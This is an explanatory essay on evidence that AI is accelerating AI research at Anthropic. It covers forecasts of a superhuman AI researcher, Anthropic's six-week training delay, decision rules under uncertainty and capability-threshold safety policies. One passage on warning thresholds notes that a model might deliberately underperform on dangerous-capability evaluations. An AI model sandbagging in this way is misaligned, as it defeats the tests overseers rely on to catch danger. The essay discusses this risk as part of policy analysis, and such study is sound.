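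### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, modellers had little direct evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research. That month METR published an assessment after its staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

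Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate, that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

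At double the old pace, Anthropic would take five years to get five years ahead of the old trend, unless progress accelerates again. The cause of the doubling therefore matters more to a forecaster than its size. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain it. It thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Such factors can speed up progress, as in the faster trend Epoch AI found among reasoning models.

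The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The scores of unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend.

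A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimated that larger speed-up in three steps. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

1. AI capability depends on both software and the computing power used in training. Growth in training computing power hasn't sped up, so software must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
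2. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has sped up, labour must have increased by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the speed-up needed today is higher still, perhaps ten times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12 times, which fits. But METR had called this kind of self-report weak evidence in May, and Cotra's second step depends on an assumption that critics dispute.

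### Dates in 2027

Lifland and colleagues worked out that METR's estimates imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone. (Eighty per cent of a doubling, on a logarithmic scale, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) Their most aggressive settings had given this less than a 4% chance. They responded by keeping the model and discarding every simulation that didn't reach 1.7 in November 2026. They also tried simpler methods, and used all of them to date the "superhuman AI researcher", an AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI:

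| Method | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| Simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of uplift | Mid-2028 |

Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given this milestone only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The four methods agree fairly well, but all draw on data from one company, so an error in that data could shift several dates at once.

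Of 10,000 simulations with the most aggressive settings, fewer than 400 would pass the filter. These are a good guide to the future if the true inputs were extreme and the equations were right, but they may be a bad guide if something outside the equations caused the speed-up. When the modellers also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted dates moved later. They examined several explanations for why the original model had gone wrong and reached no firm conclusion.

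### Computing power and the missing link

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and some critics think this will stop the acceleration. On the strictest version of this view, extra research labour barely helps unless computing power grows faster too. Cotra's second step rules that out by assuming that software progress always rises with the square root of labour. Ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the progress, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress. Adding a ceiling of five times the progress to the same formula would not change the result for today's tenfold labour, but it would halve the result for the hundredfold labour to come. Current data therefore can't show whether such a ceiling exists.

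Eth and Davidson had considered both this objection and the months it takes to train a new system, and argued that AI researchers might find ways around both problems. Davidson first wrote that METR's finding "rules out" strong bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse. Six days later, in the revised *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme view. He still found it plausible that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, or that some discoveries require ever larger training runs. He concluded that an intelligence explosion had become more likely but "could still go either way". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR saw no obvious bottleneck in the next year, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of several specific ones.

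In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) made two further criticisms. One is that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training as a cause of the acceleration, but growth in computing power for experiments is a likely cause. If so, AI's own contribution is smaller than 80%, and simulations filtered to match 1.7 have the wrong starting point.

Tadepalli also criticizes the AI Futures Model for treating the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that can do all white-collar work as more of the same research. People who expect slower progress often think this step needs data from other fields, which AI can't collect just by thinking faster. METR studied only AI research, so its findings don't bear on that dispute.

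Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 70% chance of a superhuman AI researcher by the middle of 2027. If there is then an 80% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work follows before 2028, the overall chance of such AI by then is 56%. If the chance of that second step is only 30%, the overall chance is 21%. No measurement at Anthropic can settle which figure to use for the second step.

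### A delay of two or three days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*). Lifland (2026) reported the next day, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

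The model can be more reliable about the difference between two dates than about either date, which is why it can give such a precise estimate even though its dates had just moved by more than a year. Each simulation runs twice with the same inputs, once with the delay and once without. If dangerous capabilities arrive in March 2027 in one simulation and in 2030 in another, the delay may still shift both dates by about three days, so most of the uncertainty about the date cancels out of the difference.

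Uncertainty about the equations doesn't cancel out. The estimated delay is so short because, in the model, research continues during the six weeks and matters much more than the timing of one large training run. If many discoveries depend on large runs, as Davidson thinks possible, the true delay could be much closer to six weeks. Running more simulations wouldn't reveal this, because they all use the same equations. Lifland thought the model underestimated the delay, but only slightly.

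Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one. In Lifland's simulations, this wait, if kept throughout the takeoff, would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two weeks and the automation of white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The second delay is longer because each late model also slows work on its successor. Lifland attached "high uncertainty" to the estimates for the longer wait.

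Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Because they and Lifland used the same model, their agreement is a check on the arithmetic, not independent evidence about the world.

### A probability given the model

If 60% of simulations contain a jump, the probability of a jump is 60% given that the equations are right and the inputs have the chosen ranges. A forecaster who wants the probability of a jump has to add the case where the model is wrong:

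chance of a jump = (chance the model is right × chance of a jump if it is) + (chance the model is wrong × chance of a jump if it is)

Suppose a forecaster's model gives a jump a 60% chance, and she thinks the model is as likely to be right as wrong. If a jump has a 5% chance when the model is wrong, her overall probability is 32.5%. If that chance is 50%, her overall probability is 55%. She can't get the 5% or the 50% from the simulations. Both are hard to estimate for the same reason as the probability of a catch-all hypothesis, because a model can be wrong in ways nobody has thought of.

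Evidence can still change how much she trusts the model. Suppose that before METR's report she was 80% confident in the model, which gave the reported speed-up a 4% chance, and that she put the chance at 30% if the model was wrong. The report should lower her confidence to about 35%. Filtering the simulations leaves out this step because it assumes that one of them is right.

The 35–65% probability of automating all white-collar work before 2028 is the range of overall forecasts by the AI Futures Project's members. They reached these forecasts after weighing the simulations against simpler methods and other evidence, rather than simply publishing the filtered output. The forecasts are credences, so a planner has to judge them partly by the members' track records.

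## Acting when no probability is agreed

A planner who has weighed the forecasters' track records may still not trust any single probability. The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the LEAP panel are far apart, and she has to decide before anyone knows which was closer. People who defend forecasts often say she can't avoid a probability, because every choice implies one. In their view, whether she pays to prepare for a jump shows whether she thinks one is likely enough to justify the cost.

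### One safeguard and two ranges

Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and prevents a loss of $20 billion if a jump comes. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is $20 billion times the chance of a jump, so the safeguard is worth buying if that chance is above 5%.

If forecasters' estimates run from 10% to 40%, the expected loss without the safeguard is between 2 and 8. Every forecaster in that range should want to buy the safeguard, so the planner doesn't need to decide which of them is right. If the estimates run from 1% to 40%, the expected loss is between 0.2 and 8, and the forecasters disagree about whether to buy it.

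She may still be able to settle the second case by studying the size of the loss instead of its probability. If the loss would be 200, the break-even probability falls to 0.5%, and the whole range is above that.

Someone who buys the safeguard may put the chance of a jump at 6% or at 90%, so the choice implies at most that their probability is above 5%.

### Rules for the unsettled case

Keynes thought that people without a calculable probability fall back on conventions, such as copying the majority. Decision theorists have proposed more explicit rules.

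In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out a rule called maximin expected utility. The planner works out the expected result of each option at every probability in her range, then picks the option whose worst expected result is least bad. With the range of 1–40%, she buys the safeguard because it costs 1 at every probability, while not buying has an expected cost of up to 8.

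Under this rule, a person's choices needn't imply any single probability. Suppose someone offers the planner a ticket that costs 1 and pays 20 if a jump comes. At the bottom of her range the ticket is worth only 0.2, so she refuses it. A single probability would have to be above 5% to justify buying the safeguard and below 5% to justify refusing the ticket. She is being cautious both times, but the worst case is at the top of her range when she considers the safeguard and at the bottom when she considers the ticket.

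Maximin makes the choice depend on only one end of the range. The planner would do the same with a range of 39–40% as with 1–40%, so a single alarmed forecaster can determine what she does. The rule can also lead her to reject a safeguard that may well work and would cost her only 1 if it didn't. Suppose she thinks its chance of working could be anything from 0 to 90%. In the worst case, she pays 1 and has no protection, for an expected cost of 9, against 8 if she doesn't buy it.

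*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) reports that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2023 that regulation has to allow for Knightian uncertainty that nobody can remove. Sunstein sees the appeal of maximin in such cases but warns that eliminating the worst case can be very expensive, sacrifice large benefits or create new dangers. Anthropic's chief executive describes one benefit that could be lost in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His father died of a disease for which a cure came just a few years later, and a regulator who slows AI to avoid a catastrophe may also delay cures.

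Minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, accounts for the losses from excessive caution. Regret is how much worse an option does than the best option would have done. If the chance of a jump is 1%, buying costs 0.8 more than not buying, and if it is 40%, not buying costs 7 more than buying. The planner chooses the option with the smaller maximum regret, which is buying.

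Minimax regret has a stranger flaw, which is that an option the planner rejects can change her choice between the other two. Suppose she could instead put her money into a project that earns 10 if no jump comes and loses 100 if one does. These are the largest regrets in the range of 1–40%:

| Option | Largest regret without the project | Largest regret with the project available |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the safeguard | 0.8 | 9.9 |
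| Do nothing | 7 | 9.1 |
| Invest in the project | – | 33 |

The rule rejects the project by a wide margin. But the project would look so good if the chance of a jump were 1% that the planner would regret choosing anything else. That added regret now puts doing nothing slightly ahead of the safeguard, even though nothing about jumps or the safeguard has changed.

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making, which is more a procedure than a formula. Analysts test each option against many possible futures, look for the conditions in which it does badly, and try to improve it. Suppose the planner says an option fails if its expected cost is more than 2 above that of the better option. Buying then never fails, but doing nothing fails whenever the chance of a jump is above 15%. She can ask her colleagues whether they would bet that the chance is below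 15%, which may be easier for them to answer than what the chance is.

The result depends on how much failure she tolerates. If she allowed a gap of 10, neither option would fail and the procedure wouldn't choose between them. Analysts can also unintentionally reintroduce probabilities when they count futures. If they test every whole percentage from 1% to 40%, doing nothing fails in 25 of the 40 cases. If they space the cases evenly on a logarithmic scale, it fails in only about a quarter of them. Anyone who reads "fails in 25 cases out of 40" as a chance of failure has run into the problem Keynes found with specific volume and density.

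### Harms that nobody has listed

All these rules assume that the planner can list what might go wrong. Carpenter and colleagues think this is the main difficulty with advanced AI. Knight's uncertainty concerns known events without known probabilities, they write, but with AI people can't even list the events. They divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not seen, and those that have happened. Their proposal is meant to move events from the first group to the second:

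1. One team writes detailed scenarios of catastrophes.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each scenario is and how much damage it would do.
3. Decision-makers combine the estimates, and the process starts again.

The American government already asks insurers for something similar. For a 2024 exercise on terrorism risk, insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers after a kind of attack that had never occurred. In the government's scenario, a car bomb with 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium goes off at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest.

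Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model in which catastrophes occur at random and each causes a loss of random size. The expected yearly loss is the average number of catastrophes a year times the average loss from each. As an invented example, suppose known kinds of AI accident happen once in ten years and cost 5 on average, for an expected loss of 0.5 a year. If the scenario writers then think of an accident that might happen once in 50 years and would cost 40, the total rises to 1.3. An insurer who used only past accidents would have charged less than half of what was needed to cover the expected loss.

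Separating the two groups matters because people who have spent weeks on a story may come to believe it. Carpenter and colleagues also expect detail to restrain pessimism, since an underwriter can ask how each step would happen. But psychologists have found that people often judge a detailed story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, even though it can't be. Underwriters may make the same mistake, and they have no claims data to correct it when an event has never happened.

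Carpenter and colleagues write that probability loses much of its meaning when nobody can list the outcomes, yet they propose producing more probabilities as the remedy. These positions are consistent if probabilities are missing partly because institutions have failed to produce them. Carpenter and colleagues point out that medicine took more than a century to build the vocabulary, tests and reporting systems that let people count the harms of drugs. However many scenarios people write, they still cannot assign probabilities to the catastrophes they haven't imagined.

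### Acting on a measurement

A planner could also wait until AI systems show a dangerous ability and then act, which doesn't require forecasting when the ability will appear. Several AI companies have rules of this kind. Each company names an ability, tests its models for it or for some simpler ability that should appear first, and promises stronger safeguards once a model passes the tests.

Carpenter and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which RAND had teams of researchers play terrorists planning a biological attack. Having a language model made little difference to their plans. That was useful evidence about the models of the time, but Carpenter and colleagues ask whether the same teams would find something deadlier later on.

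The rule works only if the warning comes early enough. Suppose an index of AI capability rises 14 points a year, and a company sets its warning level seven points below the level it considers dangerous. Models then take six months to get from one level to the other, so a company that tests every three months has at least three months to act. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, models cover the seven points in three months, and they may pass both levels between one test and the next. A single release that gains eight points could also pass both levels at once, even if average progress is slow.

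Barnett and Thiergart describe this failure and a worse one, in which the simpler ability and the dangerous one appear at the same time. A better way of using existing models could improve both, and then more frequent tests wouldn't help. They add that evaluators test only for dangers they have thought of, and that a model might deliberately do badly on the tests.

Relying on warnings therefore still requires a forecast. A company that sets its warning level seven points below the danger level is betting that capability will seldom rise by more than that between tests. The planner with the safeguard also has to judge how often a warning will come in time. Suppose warnings precede 80% of jumps, and she waits for one before buying. If a jump comes, waiting costs her 1 four times out of five and 20 the fifth time, an average of 4.8. Leaving aside false alarms, she should wait if the chance of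 a jump is below about 21%, and buy now if it is higher. If warnings precede only half of jumps, that threshold falls to 9.5%. With a range of 1–40% for the chance of a jump, she still can't say whether waiting or buying now is better, though waiting for the warning always beats doing nothing.

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models that reach certain levels of capability. Such a cap would work even if no test detected the danger. But the right level for the cap would still depend on how much progress a given amount of computing power is likely to produce.

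### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in Anthropic's safety policy. One way to meet it is to have a model that could replace all the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of progress in one year, measured against the pace before AI contributed much. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of that doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

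Measurement didn't settle whether this had happened. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the company's report, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR's November estimate was about 2, with a range that Mowshowitz gives as roughly 1.3 to 3. Cotra concluded from that assessment that Anthropic had passed the threshold. But the range includes values on both sides of 2, so it doesn't settle the question, just as a range of 1–40% doesn't settle whether a probability is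 above a break-even point of 5%.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment saying that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns where the research is going rather than any single model.

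A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place. On 2 November Anthropic added to its filing that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A rule that required proof would probably lead to the same mistake.

The drawback is that outsiders can no longer check the trigger. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic's redactions kept it from describing. Zinner notes that the filing leaves out which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects and when. Without those details or a probability, the forecast can't be scored, and "expect" could mean 55% or 95%.

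Even with a precise trigger, the company would have some discretion. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicted in August that if a model crossed a line harmlessly, the company would change the line or find a way to ignore it. He also predicted that if a model was obviously dangerous, the company would act even if the model hadn't technically crossed the line. He would prefer companies to honour a threshold even when crossing it seems harmless. If he is right about their behaviour, a company's actions would depend less on the written rule than on its own estimate of the danger.

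### A delay without a published probability

Anthropic disclosed its six-week training delay twenty days after that filing. Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had decided its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time. It wanted the extra time mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers thieves would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary.

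Amodei gives no probability of theft, misalignment or a jump when he explains the delay. Elsewhere in the essay he denies that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. This is a reason not to quote one probability for all circumstances, but it still allows separate probabilities of disaster with and without the delay. The case for delaying depends on the difference between the two.

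One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might see an 80% chance of things going well if it builds advanced AI quickly and 60% if a rival does, which would explain why it slows down a little but doesn't stop. Another guessed that Amodei puts the chance of catastrophe below 1% if his own company gets there first, which also fits that decision.

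A third commenter asked whether the delay was a sacrifice at all, since Anthropic might have just finished training one set of models and been about to use its computing power to refine them anyway. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But an outsider who doesn't know what a company gave up by making a choice can't infer the company's probability from it, not even whether that probability is above or below a break-even point.

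### Whether the numbers are dispensable or hidden

The planner can sometimes decide without an agreed probability. With a range of 10–40%, she buys the safeguard, and a better forecast wouldn't change her decision. Similarly, Anthropic's managers could have agreed on a delay even if their estimates of the danger differed by a factor of ten, provided that even the least worried of them thought the delay was justified.

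When the range straddles the break-even point, the choice of rule does the work that a probability would have done. For the simple choice between buying the safeguard and doing nothing, with a range of 1–40%, each rule sets a maximum price, and an ordinary expected-value calculation would set the same price at some single probability:

| Rule | Most she would pay for the safeguard | Probability that gives the same price |
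|---|---|---|
| Maximin expected utility | 8 | 40% |
| Minimax regret | 4.1 | 20.5% |
| Avoiding the worst outcome, whatever its chance | 20 | 100% |

A planner who follows one of these rules may have no probability in mind, and the maximin planner who refused the ticket has no single probability that explains all her choices. But she still has to justify paying up to 8 instead of 4.1, which is hard to do without discussing how likely a jump is.

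Describing a risk in words can also imply a probability without stating it. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report called the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that conclusion inadequately supported. "Very low" could mean 1% or one in 100,000, and if the potential loss is large enough, those two probabilities would justify opposite decisions. Amodei's proposed legislation would let the government block models that pose an "unacceptable" risk, so an agency would have to decide what chance of disaster is acceptable, even if it didn't write down a figure.

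An organisation that can't defend a probability can at least publish its break-even point. If Anthropic judged that a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as a six-week delay, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which suggests that most of that reduction would have to come from better security and alignment. Critics could then argue about whether six weeks' work on those is enough.
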